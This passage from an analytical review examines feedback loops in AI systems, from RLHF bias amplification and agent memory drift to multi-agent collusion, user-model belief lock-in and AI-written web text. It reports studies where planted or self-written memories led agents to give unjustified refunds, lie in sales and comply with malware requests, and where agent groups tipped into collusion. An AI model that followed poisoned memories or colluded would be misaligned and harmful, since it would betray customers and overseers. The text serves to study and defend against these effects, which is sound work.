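Hahm and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the falling share of pairs in which only the preferred reply mentioned "AI". This is probably part of the explanation, but the old pairs stayed in the pool, which by the fifth round held about 2,600 pairs that favoured the word and only about six that counted against it. In a separate test, a dataset with just 5 percent of such one-sided pairs was enough to amplify the bias when a reward model chose the best of several replies. The quality of the replies also improved more slowly in the fifth round, so the last reward model may have been worse at judging replies in general.

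The bias could end up lower in the fifth round than in the first because every round restarted from a model that mentioned "AI" in 19 percent of its replies. If each round had continued from the previous round's model, the later rounds would have started with the bias near 100 percent, and it would have stayed there because the data lacked contrast. When the signal runs out, a trait stops growing but does not reverse. The signal can also return, as it did in the fifth round, when one-sided pairs rose to 10 percent of the new data, probably because the model from the fourth round had begun to vary again. Hahm and colleagues engineered the link between the word and quality, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

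Retraining the reward model can make its errors worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse a loop in which the language model learns to produce poor outputs that the reward model overrates. They show that new feedback on those outputs can reinforce the error instead of correcting it. In their small-scale tests, this was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Standard training treats the reward model as fixed and ignores how current outputs will change it. Gauthier and colleagues propose adding a penalty based on how an output would shift the reward model at its next retraining. This prevented alignment collapse in simulations and in a test with a language model of 1 billion parameters.

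The amount of training material can determine whether a model stops learning while it is still accurate or after its answers have degenerated. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model by majority vote on the 30 problems of a single competition, it soon settled on one answer to each problem. Learning stopped because no disagreement was left, and accuracy stayed high. On DAPO, the model had a long supply of new problems and kept earning rewards for further agreement, until it learned to give every problem the same answer.

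Some traits have no natural ceiling. A reply can always be a little longer or more flattering, whereas it either mentions "AI" or does not. Suppose flattery follows a bell curve across replies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each extra point makes users 2 percent more likely to keep a reply. Selection then raises the average by about 2 points per round without narrowing the curve, because the next model again produces some replies that are more flattering than the previous model's typical replies. The proof by Ferbach and colleagues that variety vanishes does not apply here because it assumes that rewards have an upper limit. This kind of loop stops increasing flattery only when users stop wanting more of it.

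## Can an agent's memory change its behaviour without retraining?

An agent's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed, because the text it reads before each task includes a record of its own past work. It tends to imitate whatever the retrieved episodes show as successful. Each new attempt then gets a score or a reaction and goes into memory, in full or as a short lesson.

The loop gain of a stored habit is the average number of new stored episodes that one stored episode leads to. Suppose the software retrieves the record of an unjustified refund in five later conversations, the agent copies it in 30 percent of them, and customers rate 80 percent of the copies highly enough for the agent to store them as successes. Each record produces an average of 5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.2 new ones, so unjustified refunds become more common. If the agent copied the record only 20 percent of the time,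 the gain would be 0.8 and the habit would die out.

### Why a single entry can matter

Training on one refund among thousands of conversations barely changes a model's weights, but retrieval is far more selective. If the software retrieves the three closest matches from a store of 10,000 records, a single record can be a third of the examples the agent sees, even though it is only 0.01 percent of the store.

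The way an agent summarizes its record can give a single entry even more weight. In the service simulation by Shao and colleagues, the agent's prompt listed past successes and failures, along with the success rate of each possible action. Suppose explaining the company's policy has satisfied 40 customers out of 50 (80 percent). If the agent then tries one refund and the customer is delighted, refunds have a success rate of 100 percent. An agent that always picked the action with the best rate would now give refunds every time. If that first customer had been unhappy, the rate would be zero and the agent would never try a refund again. A language model might not follow the rates so strictly, but they would still push it towards the same choices.

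### Ordinary coding lessons and harmful requests

Memories can also change behaviour unrelated to their content. Shao and colleagues ran a coding agent called SE-Agent on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. Over three rounds, the agent worked on 50 real software problems and summarised its experience as strategies and lessons. This raised its success rate on a set of 50 such problems from 46 to 60 percent.

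The team then gave the model 160 requests for malicious software. Without the stored lessons, it refused 159 of them (99.4 percent). With the lessons in its context, it refused 87 (54.4 percent). Successful harmful responses rose from 1 to 33, and the remaining 40 responses were neither refusals nor successes.

The lessons came from ordinary bug fixing, so nothing in the loop had rewarded the agent for complying with harmful requests. The loss of refusals looks like a side effect, as it did when models trained on coding tasks they had created themselves. But besides adding the lessons, the prompt with memory encouraged the model to learn from earlier successes and use them to complete the current task. Some of the drop may come from that encouragement, or from a long context full of programming. A control with other text of the same length would help to separate these causes. The team tested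 the model only before the first round and after the last, so it is unclear whether refusals fell gradually or all at once.

A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, showed a similar effect. It refused 46.3 percent of the malicious requests before it built up a memory of programming exercises and 11.9 percent afterwards. Its starting rate was 36.3 percent in another experiment in the same paper, so the set-up alone can change the refusal rate by ten points, but that is much less than the 34-point drop.

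As a simple remedy, Shao and colleagues told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently. SE-Agent's refusals rose from 87 to 107, recovering 20 of the 72 it had lost, and its successful harmful responses fell from 33 to 21. The instruction did not reduce the agent's success rate on software problems.

### One rewarded refund

The refund simulation is the clearest example of a sudden change. Language models played the customer, the service agent and an evaluator who rated each answer, and the agent's memory started empty. Shao and colleagues tested the agent on 10 queries every 10 rounds. Its safety held steady until the check at round 60, when it collapsed. The well-rated refund appears in the logs for the ten rounds before that check.

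Ten queries are too few to rule out a slower decline before the collapse. If the true rate of unsafe answers had already reached 10 percent, the agent would still have passed all ten queries 35 percent of the time. The paper doesn't say how many times this test was repeated, and it describes only one history. The three runs it mentions belong to a different test, with hand-written memories. The evaluator prompt in the appendix doesn't explain how the refund agent earned its ratings, because it concerns a sales agent and awards high scores for lying about a drone.

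Even so, the mechanism is plausible, and it can take effect suddenly. Suppose each round has a 2 percent chance of producing an unjustified but well-rated refund, and that the first such refund is enough to change the agent's behaviour. Half of all agents would then change within about 34 rounds, and 13 percent would still be unchanged after 100. An average over many agents would show a smooth decline even though each agent that changed did so abruptly. Repeating the simulation would therefore be informative only if the team reported each run separately.

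### Does tool use tip or slide?

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, claim that learning from experience can cause a "phase transition" in an agent, in which immediate rewards replace its training as the main influence on its behaviour. They tested single agents on mathematics. An agent could write and run Python code, with a penalty of 0.7 units, or reason without tools, with a penalty of 0.2. It first solved some easy problems that didn't require the tool, then saw a summary of its choices and rewards before being given a hard problem.

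The team had trained two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B to use the tool, one with DPO and the other with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same problem. The GRPO reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for using the tool. The table shows how often, in percent, these two versions and the original model used the tool on 157 hard problems.

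| Rounds of experience | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3 | 41.4 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 22.3 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2 | 58.6 | 45.2 | 36.9 | 37.6 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2 | 52.9 | 38.2 | 32.5 | 27.4 | 24.8 |

The GRPO model's tool use fell by 15.9, 8.9, 5.7, 4.5 and 5.1 points in successive rounds. The last drop was larger than the one before it by only one problem out of 157. If the model had lost 21 percent of its remaining tool use in every round, the levels would have been 45, 36, 28, 22 and 18 percent, which is close to what happened. Han and colleagues write that the Qwen models' sharpest drop came between the second and third rounds, but in their own figures it came earlier for all three models. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use fell from 59 to 48 percent in the first round and then stayed roughly level.

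A phase transition should include a period when the change speeds up, and the GRPO model shows none. There could still be sudden switches behind the averages, since the model either uses the tool on a given problem or doesn't. If each round it permanently stopped using the tool on one in five of the problems where it still did, each switch would be abrupt, but the average would fall just as smoothly. The problems would have no common tipping point, because the chance of switching would be the same in every round.

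It is also unclear whether the agent lost reward overall by using the tool less. Between the start and the fifth round, the GRPO model's tool use fell by 40 points and its accuracy by 14 points. Using the tool less saved it about 0.20 units per problem. Han and colleagues set the reward for a hard problem at 5.0, so the drop in accuracy lost it 0.70 units, more than it saved. But their sample prompt, which contains an olympiad problem, offers only 1.2 for a correct answer. With that reward, the loss is 0.17 units, slightly less than the saving. The experiment shows that a few rewarded episodes can override a trained habit, but tool use is a weak proxy for a value.

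### Why a group of agents can tip

There is good theoretical reason to expect a tipping point when several agents learn from a shared history. Han and colleagues had eight copies of Qwen3-8B play a three-round game in which each could see what the others had done. In each round, every agent decided whether to collude. If at least t agents colluded, everyone's capital grew by 20 percent. If fewer did, the colluders lost 20 percent and the others kept what they had.

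An agent's choice affects its own payoff in only two cases. If exactly t − 1 others collude, the agent makes the collusion succeed by joining and gains 20 percent. If fewer than t − 1 collude, it loses 20 percent by joining. A self-interested agent should therefore collude when it thinks exactly t − 1 others are more likely to collude than fewer than t − 1. If it expects each of the other seven agents to collude independently with the same probability, we can calculate how high that probability must be.

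| Colluders needed (t) | Expected rate above which colluding pays | What Han and colleagues observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | Collusion rose |
| 4 | 46.5% | Collusion rose |
| 6 | 71.5% | Collusion mostly fell |
| 8 | 90.6% | Collusion fell, often to near zero |

With t = 4, agents who expect a collusion rate of 45 percent should all hold back, and agents who expect 48 percent should all join in. Either outcome then reinforces itself in the next round. The group has two stable patterns, separated by an unstable point called the critical mass. A single agent doing mathematics has no such point, because its reward for skipping the tool doesn't depend on how many others skip it.

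A larger reward lowers the critical mass. The most generous payoff, which increased everyone's capital by 80 percent on success, lowers the critical rate from 71.5 to about 52 percent. Among agents without special training, collusion at t = 6 rose only under this payoff.

Training the agents not to collude lowered their initial collusion rate more than their final one. With t = 4, the initial rate was 76.8 percent for untrained agents, 57.1 percent after DPO and 35.7 percent after GRPO. The GRPO rate is below the critical rate, yet collusion still rose because the outcome depends on what happens within each group. In one GRPO group that Han and colleagues traced, five of the eight agents happened to collude in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. They also report a second-round collusion rate of 100 percent for GRPO groups that had succeeded in the first round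 at this threshold, which is inconsistent with the one agent in the traced group that did not collude in the second round.

These results rest on very few groups. The three percentages match 43, 32 and 20 decisions out of 56, consistent with seven groups of eight agents, so at most five of the GRPO groups can have succeeded in the first round. The agents also had little reason to think they were doing anything wrong, because their prompts described collusion as investing in a shared pool, and a successful investment benefited everyone. The experiment is good evidence that expectations can tip a group into colluding, but weaker evidence that they would do so if the agents recognized the conduct as forbidden.

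### Planted memories and self-produced drift

Misleading records can enter an agent's memory because someone plants them or because the agent writes them itself. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats planted records as an external threat, distinct from drift that arises within the memory system. Experiments with planted records test only whether the agent imitates what it retrieves, not whether it would have produced such records itself.

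Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases of this kind about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent six past episodes, three successful and three failed, in which a questionable action had tended to earn better ratings. People and an AI judge both scored one run. By the AI judge's count, unsafe answers ranged from 14 of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model gave an unsafe answer without the memories. The seven models gave unsafe answers in 63 of 70 customer service cases but only 22 of 70 finance cases, possibly because some finance requests were so plainly dangerous or illegal that the models' safety training outweighed the memories.

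*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the same design on 11 models available in January 2026. In ten of them, adding memory raised the rate of unsafe answers to the service cases from 0–10 percent to 90–100 percent. GPT-5.2 went from 0 to 100 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four areas, so a model can evidently read such a record without following it. The sales cases are less informative about memory because the other ten models gave unsafe answers to 40 to 80 percent of them even without it.

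Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, added a short feedback loop to planted memories. They tested nine models on 108 requests for advice and 83 tasks that involved tools such as email. Each model started with a mixture of sound and misleading records and dealt with three related requests in turn, and its own answers joined the store after each one. In half of the runs the store also received feedback from a simulated user who praised risky shortcuts and criticized caution. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe responses, calculated from the results for each model. (Some of the averages in the paper's text do not match those results.)

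| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, no feedback | 76 | 78 | 75 |
| Advice, biased feedback | 76 | 84 | 86 |
| Tool tasks, no feedback | 76 | 82 | 84 |
| Tool tasks, biased feedback | 75 | 86 | 90 |

Storing the models' own answers did not make their advice worse on average, but biased feedback made it about 10 points worse in the third round. On the tool tasks, results worsened steadily even without feedback, probably because the later tasks were harder. Two models that Xie and colleagues also tested without memory worsened just as much, from 77 or 78 percent unsafe in the first round to 88 or 89 percent in the third. A fair test of feedback compares results with and without it in the third round, where it added 6 points.

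The best evidence on drift that an agent produces itself comes from *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026). The team built a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The assistant carried out five ordinary tasks, received feedback on its performance, and could revise either its instructions, its memory or its tools. The team then froze it and gave it five new tasks that it could complete either safely or unsafely. An identical agent that had never revised anything attempted the same tasks.

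The agents that had revised themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests (44 percent), and their unchanged counterparts failed none. This gap is partly a product of the method, because the team's software repeatedly rewrote the tasks to find cases where only the revised agent failed. A fairer comparison includes every version of the tasks that the software tried. On those, the revised agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 percent) and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24 percent). This difference of 8 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but these tasks also came from the search for failures.

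Revised memories led to failures in 37 percent of the selected tests, about the same as revised instructions, while revised tools led to failures in 56 percent. Failure rates varied more between models than between types of revision. With revised memories, Kimi K2.5 failed 70 percent of the tests and Grok 4.3 failed 19 percent.

### What summaries leave out

Agents cannot keep everything in full, so they condense old records, and later condense the summaries. Lam and colleagues call the gradual distortion of facts through repeated summarizing "semantic drift". One way it can do harm is by removing the context that determines when or where a piece of information applies. Many of the memory failures in SEABENCH occurred because an update dropped this kind of context.

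Suppose an agent's first note reads "Refunded the customer because the parcel arrived broken." A shorter version might be "Refunded the customer, who was pleased", and a later one "Refunds please customers." Each is a fair summary of the one before, but the last has turned a decision about a broken parcel into a general rule. If each rewrite has a 90 percent chance of keeping the condition that the parcel was broken, that condition has only about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten rewrites. Once it is gone, no later summary can recover it unless the system has kept the original record. This kind of drift makes notes more general, because a note that loses its conditions applies to more situations.

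Lam and colleagues propose that agents check new memories for consistency and anchor them to original records before storing them. Their paper is conceptual, and they don't measure the drift or the remedy's effect on it.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, measured how unreliable memory writing can be. When they rebuilt the memory of a system called EvolveMem from the same conversations with the same code, 17 percent of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, about five times as many as when it answered twice from one fixed memory. They measured the effect of a single rebuild, so the result does not show that errors accumulate over repeated rebuilds.

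A study of four methods for improving an AI agent's memory suggests that many memory loops slow down by themselves. In each method, the agent repeatedly evaluates a memory system, revises it and keeps the revisions that raise its score. Scores typically improved in the first few rounds and then levelled off. At least half of the accepted revisions changed the score by no more than it might ordinarily vary between evaluations. Revisions also broke answers that had been correct, mostly because they changed components that all questions shared. Over successive rounds, revisions fixed fewer wrong answers but kept breaking correct ones. One method, MemPro, gained 16 points on the questions it used for development but only 4 on new ones.

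Harmful habits may not level off the way accuracy did in Fang and colleagues' study. A revision that fixes one answer and breaks another doesn't improve overall accuracy, but an agent that gives unjustified refunds will keep getting high ratings as long as only customers judge it.

### Does deleting the memory restore the behaviour?

Because the weights never changed, deleting everything an agent has written should restore its original behaviour, provided its tools and instructions are also reset. The comparisons with and without memory support this. In Shao and colleagues' 40 cases, the models that followed bad memories gave no unsafe answers without those memories.

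However, deleting a memory removes only the behaviour that the memory caused, and the size of that effect varied in Xie and colleagues' control runs. Without memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unsafe advice in the first round fell from 67 to 27 percent, and the smaller Qwen3-32B's fell from 85 to 51 percent. In the tool tasks, removing the memory made almost no difference, and about 77 percent of Qwen3-32B's responses were unsafe either way.

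Complete deletion also removes anything useful the agent has learned, which for SE-Agent was the improvement from 46 to 60 percent. An operator would rather remove only the harmful entries, but these can be hard to find. By the time anyone notices the refunds, the first one may have led to dozens of well-rated copies, a general lesson about pleasing customers and a revised set of instructions. Deleting the original record would leave all of these in place. Das and colleagues concede that they cannot trace a failure to a particular revision from their comparison. To do that, they would need to compare the revised agent with one that was identical except for that revision. This second comparison would also show whether selective deletion works.

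Xie and colleagues tried correcting misleading memories instead of deleting them. They gave the models a tool for rewriting the memories and, for the advice questions, a web search to check them. This cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unsafe advice in the first round from 67 to 19 percent, but with biased feedback the rate rose to 30 percent by the third round.

If nobody edits the memory, a habit may persist for some time after its original cause is removed. Suppose the company tells its evaluators to stop rewarding unjustified refunds. If the agent has given only one, a single bad rating lowers the success rate of refunds from 100 to 50 percent, well below the 80 percent for explaining the policy. If it has given 40 and customers liked 38 of them, it takes eight bad ratings in a row to bring the rate below 80 percent. This delay is a form of hysteresis caused by the accumulated record, and it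 gets stronger the longer the habit lasts.

Automatic forgetting might not help either, because it can preserve the records behind an active habit. Lam and colleagues describe a rule that lowers a memory's weight according to the time since the agent last retrieved it successfully. In the rule's simplest form, with a time scale of 30 days, a memory unused for a month keeps 37 percent of its weight, while one retrieved every day never falls below 97 percent.

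Deleting a lesson from an agent's memory does not undo all of its effects. Other agents may have copied the lesson into their own memory, and a developer may have trained a later model on the agent's conversations, which could have put the habit into that model's weights. Customers who now expect refunds will keep asking for them.

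## Can the loop run through users and the public web?

A model influences its users' judgements, requests and published writing, and later models may learn from all three. Deleting an agent's memory doesn't remove what its users have learned from it. This route is hard to study because nobody records which human writing a model has influenced. Predictive policing has a similar feedback loop, but its influence is easier to trace.

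### Patrols that create their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers discover crimes only where they go, and each discovery adds a record that leads the software to send more patrols there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents two neighbourhoods by red and black balls in an urn, with one ball for each recorded crime. Each day, a ball is drawn at random and put back, and its colour determines where the only officer goes. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour is added.

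If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, each one's share of the patrols settles at a random level. With ten balls of each colour at the start, the split typically ends about 11 percentage points away from even, and the process doesn't correct this. The first few discoveries matter most, because each later ball changes the proportions less.

Now suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10 percent of visits to one neighbourhood and 11 percent of visits to the other. Ensign and colleagues prove that the second neighbourhood eventually gets all the patrols, although it has only 52 percent of the crime. This can be slow. If there are ten balls of each colour at the start, and ignoring chance, the second neighbourhood would need about 37 years of daily visits to reach 60 percent of patrols. Bigger differences in crime and discarding old records both speed this up. In a simulation based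 on drug crime in Oakland, with 1 percent of records expiring each day, patrols converged over 1,000 days on the busier of two districts, although its fair share was 56.7 percent.

Calls from residents can provide a stable signal because they don't depend on where patrols go. If these calls reflect true crime rates and get half the weight, the paper's formula sends about 60 percent of patrols to the busier Oakland district instead of all of them. The calls remove most of the error in this example, but Ensign and colleagues stress that they cannot remove it completely.

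They propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to patrols. If officers spend 90 percent of their time in one area, the department ignores 90 percent of the crimes they discover there and 10 percent of those they discover elsewhere, so the extra discards offset the extra patrols. The team tested this on PredPol, a commercial system, by filtering the records it received without changing the software. In the simulations, PredPol's predictions then fluctuated around the correct ratio.

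These results assume that discoveries and reports track true crime rates, but real reports often don't. The correction also needs a log of where the officers went, and AI developers have no comparable log of their models' influence on the web.

### A ceiling on bias from scraped outputs

Taori and Hashimoto extend their photo-tagging example into a general model. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. The developer adds both to a growing dataset and trains a new model on all of it. Suppose a trained model is never more than δ more biased than its data. If the data have bias b, the new examples have an average bias of at most

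k/(m + k) · (b + δ).

The data stop becoming more biased when this equals b, which happens at b = kδ/m. The model's bias is then at most (m + k)δ/m, which is 5δ if people label one new example in five and 2δ if they label half. The gain in this calculation is k/(m + k), which stays below 1 as long as people keep contributing.

The ceiling is useful only if δ is small. Models that behave like samplers, giving each answer about as often as it appears in the data, have a small δ. An image classifier behaved this way when half of its training pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which it labelled 80 percent of the new pictures, its share of "dog" answers had risen by only 0.8 percentage points.

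A second system, which described what people in photographs were doing, failed this condition. For activities associated with women in the data, 70 percent of the people were female, but the first model answered "female" 90 percent of the time. That puts δ at 20 points and the ceiling of 5δ at 100 points, which rules nothing out. The share of "female" answers for these activities reached 97 percent within 16 rounds, and 95 percent when people labelled half of the new pictures. For male-dominated activities, the model increasingly answered "male".

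In an experiment on text, Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2 to complete sentences from the web. When the model sampled its words, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6. When it used beam search, which looks for the most probable text, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7. Of the original text, 23 percent was toxic. Under beam search, the share of toxic completions started lower, at 14.5 percent, and fell to 11.5 percent, so the loop amplified the model's departure from its data.

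The model leaves out two kinds of human influence. It assumes that people post every output, but real users post the ones they like, which adds selection to the loop. It also assumes that people keep bringing the same photographs and questions, whatever they have learned from the AI system.

### When users and a model confirm each other

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when the people supplying the data have already learned from the model. In its example, N − 1 users and one model estimate the same unknown quantity. They make noisy measurements in every round, the model learns each user's estimate, and each user learns the model's.

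Each belief has a precision, the inverse of its variance, which represents how much evidence supports it. When the model and a user update on each other's beliefs, each multiplies the other's precision by a trust weight and adds the result to its own. The weight is λ₁ when the model updates on a user and λ₂ when a user updates on the model. A weight of 1 means that the other's evidence counts as much as one's own.

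The error is to treat this evidence as independent. Suppose there are 100 users, both trust weights are 0.1, and each user has one unit of evidence. The model counts a tenth of each user's unit, which gives it 10 units. Each user then counts a tenth of the model's 10 units and gains one unit, but this is only the users' own evidence coming back. Each round trip multiplies the echo by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂,

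which is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in this case. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth if this product is at most 1 and on a false value if it is greater. With 101 participants, trust weights just above 0.1 are therefore enough for lock-in.

Above the threshold, confidence grows without limit while the belief settles at a fixed value. The echo grows exponentially but real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so new measurements soon have almost no effect on the belief. The settled belief is "false" in the sense that it never becomes exactly right, but it may be very close. With 101 participants, equal trust weights, a product of 1.1 and independent errors, it reflects roughly the first 40 rounds of everyone's measurements, and its typical error is only about 2 percent of that of a single measurement. Lock-in does more harm if everyone's early measurements were wrong in the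 same way, because better evidence would come too late to correct the belief.

Even a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may not be far above the threshold. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If a model gave all its users together the weight of one person, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require λ₂ to exceed 1, meaning that users would have to trust the model more than themselves.

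### What if people notice the echo?

The theorem assumes that nobody corrects for double counting. Qiu and colleagues also prove a version in which trust varies, but only slowly and with the product always above 1, so it does not cover people who learn to discount the model. If the product is 1.1 and one user in ten stops listening to the model, the product falls to 0.99 and the lock-in ends. If it fell to 0.9, the accumulated echo would halve about every 13 rounds, and new evidence would regain its influence. The loop can therefore run away, but it has no hysteresis unless trust depends on past events.

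However, a user who subtracted only her own contribution from the model's answer would remove about 1 percent of the echo, because the other 99 users also repeat what the model told them. To remove the rest, she would have to correct for their borrowing, which she cannot see. A developer could do more by asking people for their opinions before they consult the model.

### A simulated public and a million real chats

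Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in natural language, using GPT-4.1-Nano to play 100 people and an "authority" that could see the group's beliefs. The simulated people discussed four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and revised their views after consulting the authority. Another model scored each view from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9.

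The instructions may explain much of this movement to the extremes. They described the authority as an expert, asked for beliefs of fewer than ten words, and required an unambiguous stance. A run in which the authority could not see the group's beliefs would show how much the loop contributed.

The team looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party site over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured their diversity, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The diversity of these concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the team counted all concepts, diversity among GPT-3.5 users fell if messages that looked automated were included and rose if they were excluded.

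On the main measure, the trend also turned downward at each of the three version changes in the data. To check whether a change in users was responsible, the team tracked individual heavy users and controlled for time, language and other factors. The table compares the average change per version update with the standard deviation that the analysis left unexplained.

| Measure of diversity (value-laden concepts) | Change per update, as a share of ordinary scatter | p-value |
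|---|---|---|
| Spread across the concept tree (main measure) | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Variety of topics | −0.14 | 0.035 |
| Difference between conversations | −0.14 | 0.030 |
| Depth in the concept tree | −0.00 | 0.98 |

These effects are small, and their cause is uncertain. A new version might answer differently for reasons unrelated to its users' beliefs, and users would change their questions in response. Diversity would then drop in the same way even if the new version had been trained on no recent human data. Users may also have moved certain tasks from one model to another. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why diversity drops at these dates and call for randomized experiments. What people type is also an imperfect guide to what they believe, since someone who uses a chatbot only for work may hold as many opinions as before.

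### Do people absorb a model's bias?

Experiments provide better evidence for the step from model to person. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 volunteers sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. The correct answers were evenly split, but the volunteers chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65 percent of the time.

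A new group then judged 300 sets, seeing the network's answer after giving their own. Before this exposure, they had chosen "more sad" for 49.9 percent of sets. During it, they chose "more sad" in an average of 56.3 percent of their first answers, rising to 61.4 percent in the last block. When people replaced the network in the chain, the bias did not grow.

One turn of this loop therefore raised the bias from 3 points to an average of 6 and a final level of 11, which implies a gain of roughly 2 to 4. Glickman and Sharot did not train another network on the new answers, so they don't know whether the gain would have stayed above 1. They also don't know how long the change in people lasts.

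Most of the amplification came from the network and depended on noise in the labels. When the researchers trained a network on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it classified every set as sad, much as the photograph tagger always chose the more likely label. Chatbots that sample among many possible answers may amplify bias much less.

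The volunteers were also more willing to defer to the network than to a person, changing their answer in 33 percent of disagreements with the network but only 11 percent of disagreements with a person. In another task, with moving dots, people thought a biased algorithm had influenced them less than an accurate one, although the measured influence was equal. This makes it more plausible that such influence goes unnoticed, as Qiu and colleagues assume. But the accurate algorithm improved people's judgements, so AI's influence on users can also spread corrections.

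The effect also appeared with a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion, which showed white men in 85 percent of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing some of these pictures, people picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38 percent of the time, up from 32 percent. The choices of people who saw abstract patterns instead did not change significantly.

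Later experiments found that the direction of the bias matters. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), 782 people chose character traits for strangers' faces, first alone and then with AI recommendations. Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes strengthened people's existing bias, while those that contradicted the stereotypes reversed it. The contradicting recommendations had less influence, but explanations written by GPT-3.5 made them more persuasive. If this holds more widely, the gain is higher for deviations that match what people already believe. The researchers chose how the recommendations were biased, so the experiments measure how people respond, not how biased ordinary chatbots are.

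### How much new web text is AI-written?

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI* (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship in 10 percent of 10,000 English-language pages sampled at random in July 2026. But most web pages are older than ChatGPT. For pages published since its launch in November 2022, the figure is 35 percent, according to TechRadar's *The death of the human web*.

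About a third is probably the best estimate for new pages, but Pew Research Center could date only 10 to 15 percent of pages, and these may not be typical. Another study, quoted in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026), also estimated roughly 35 percent for websites newly published by mid-2025. That figure includes AI-assisted text, and the study links the growth of AI text to less variety of meaning and a more positive tone. Visokay and colleagues' higher figure for the whole web, 24 percent, also includes pages that AI had only edited.

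Models can also influence the text that people write. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, cite a preprint which found that words typical of chatbots have become more common in unscripted speech. They point out that this social loop can operate without any retraining. But a model's phrase reaches a later model this way only if people select it, adopt it and keep using it.

As a rough calculation, suppose AI writes 35 percent of new text and passes on a model's deviation in full, while people write the rest and pass on a fifth of the deviation. A model that reproduced this mixture exactly would have a gain of 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.2, or 0.48. A constant push would then cause about twice as much drift as it would without feedback, but the drift would level off. The gain would exceed 1 only if each round of training more than doubled the deviation in its data. This happened in Glickman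 and Sharot's network, but Roe and colleagues rarely saw any growth when they trained language models on documents by earlier models.

### Lag, filters and competing models

A long lag slows any growth without changing the gain per turn of the loop. A developer who removes a habit from a model will also keep finding it in web text from earlier versions. For now, old pages dilute the AI text. A random sample of the whole web would contain about 10 percent AI text by Pew's measure, rather than 35 percent, but this dilution weakens as new pages accumulate.

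Filtering reduces the loop's gain by lowering the share of AI text in the training data. If 35 percent of new text is AI-written and a filter removes four-fifths of it and no human text, the share falls to about 10 percent. Choosing sources can also help, since The Next Web (2026) reports that Pew found signs of AI in about 10 percent of .com pages but only around 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages. Taori and Hashimoto suggest watermarks (hidden marks in a model's output) and better detectors. But none of these methods would detect an opinion that a person picked up from a chatbot and expressed in their own words.

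Competition between models can dilute a quirk that only one of them has, but not one they all share, such as a tendency to flatter. Suppose five models write equal amounts of the web's AI text, that text makes up 35 percent of their training data, and the rest is free of their influence. If one model has a deviation of 10 points, each of the five inherits only 0.7 points in the next generation. If all five have the same deviation, each inherits 3.5 points, the same as if a single model had written all the AI text.

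Qiu and colleagues argue that personalization replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. With a single user, their threshold becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1, so the user and the model must give each other's beliefs more weight, on average, than their own. A flattering model might come close to this by returning the user's opinion with added confidence, which might also earn the user's trust. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that flattering answers increased users' trust and dependence in an experimental study by Cheng and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. If trust grows with each round of agreement, the gain grows too, and a loop that began below the threshold could cross it.

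## Has a deployed AI system shown such a loop?

In the clearest case, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" grew while its outputs were being fed back to it. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward and then found it in the training data of a later model. Three other products, GPT-4o, Grok and Cursor's Composer, also learned from their own outputs or read them back. None of the four cases includes the measurements needed to show a loop gain above 1.

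### Goblins in ChatGPT

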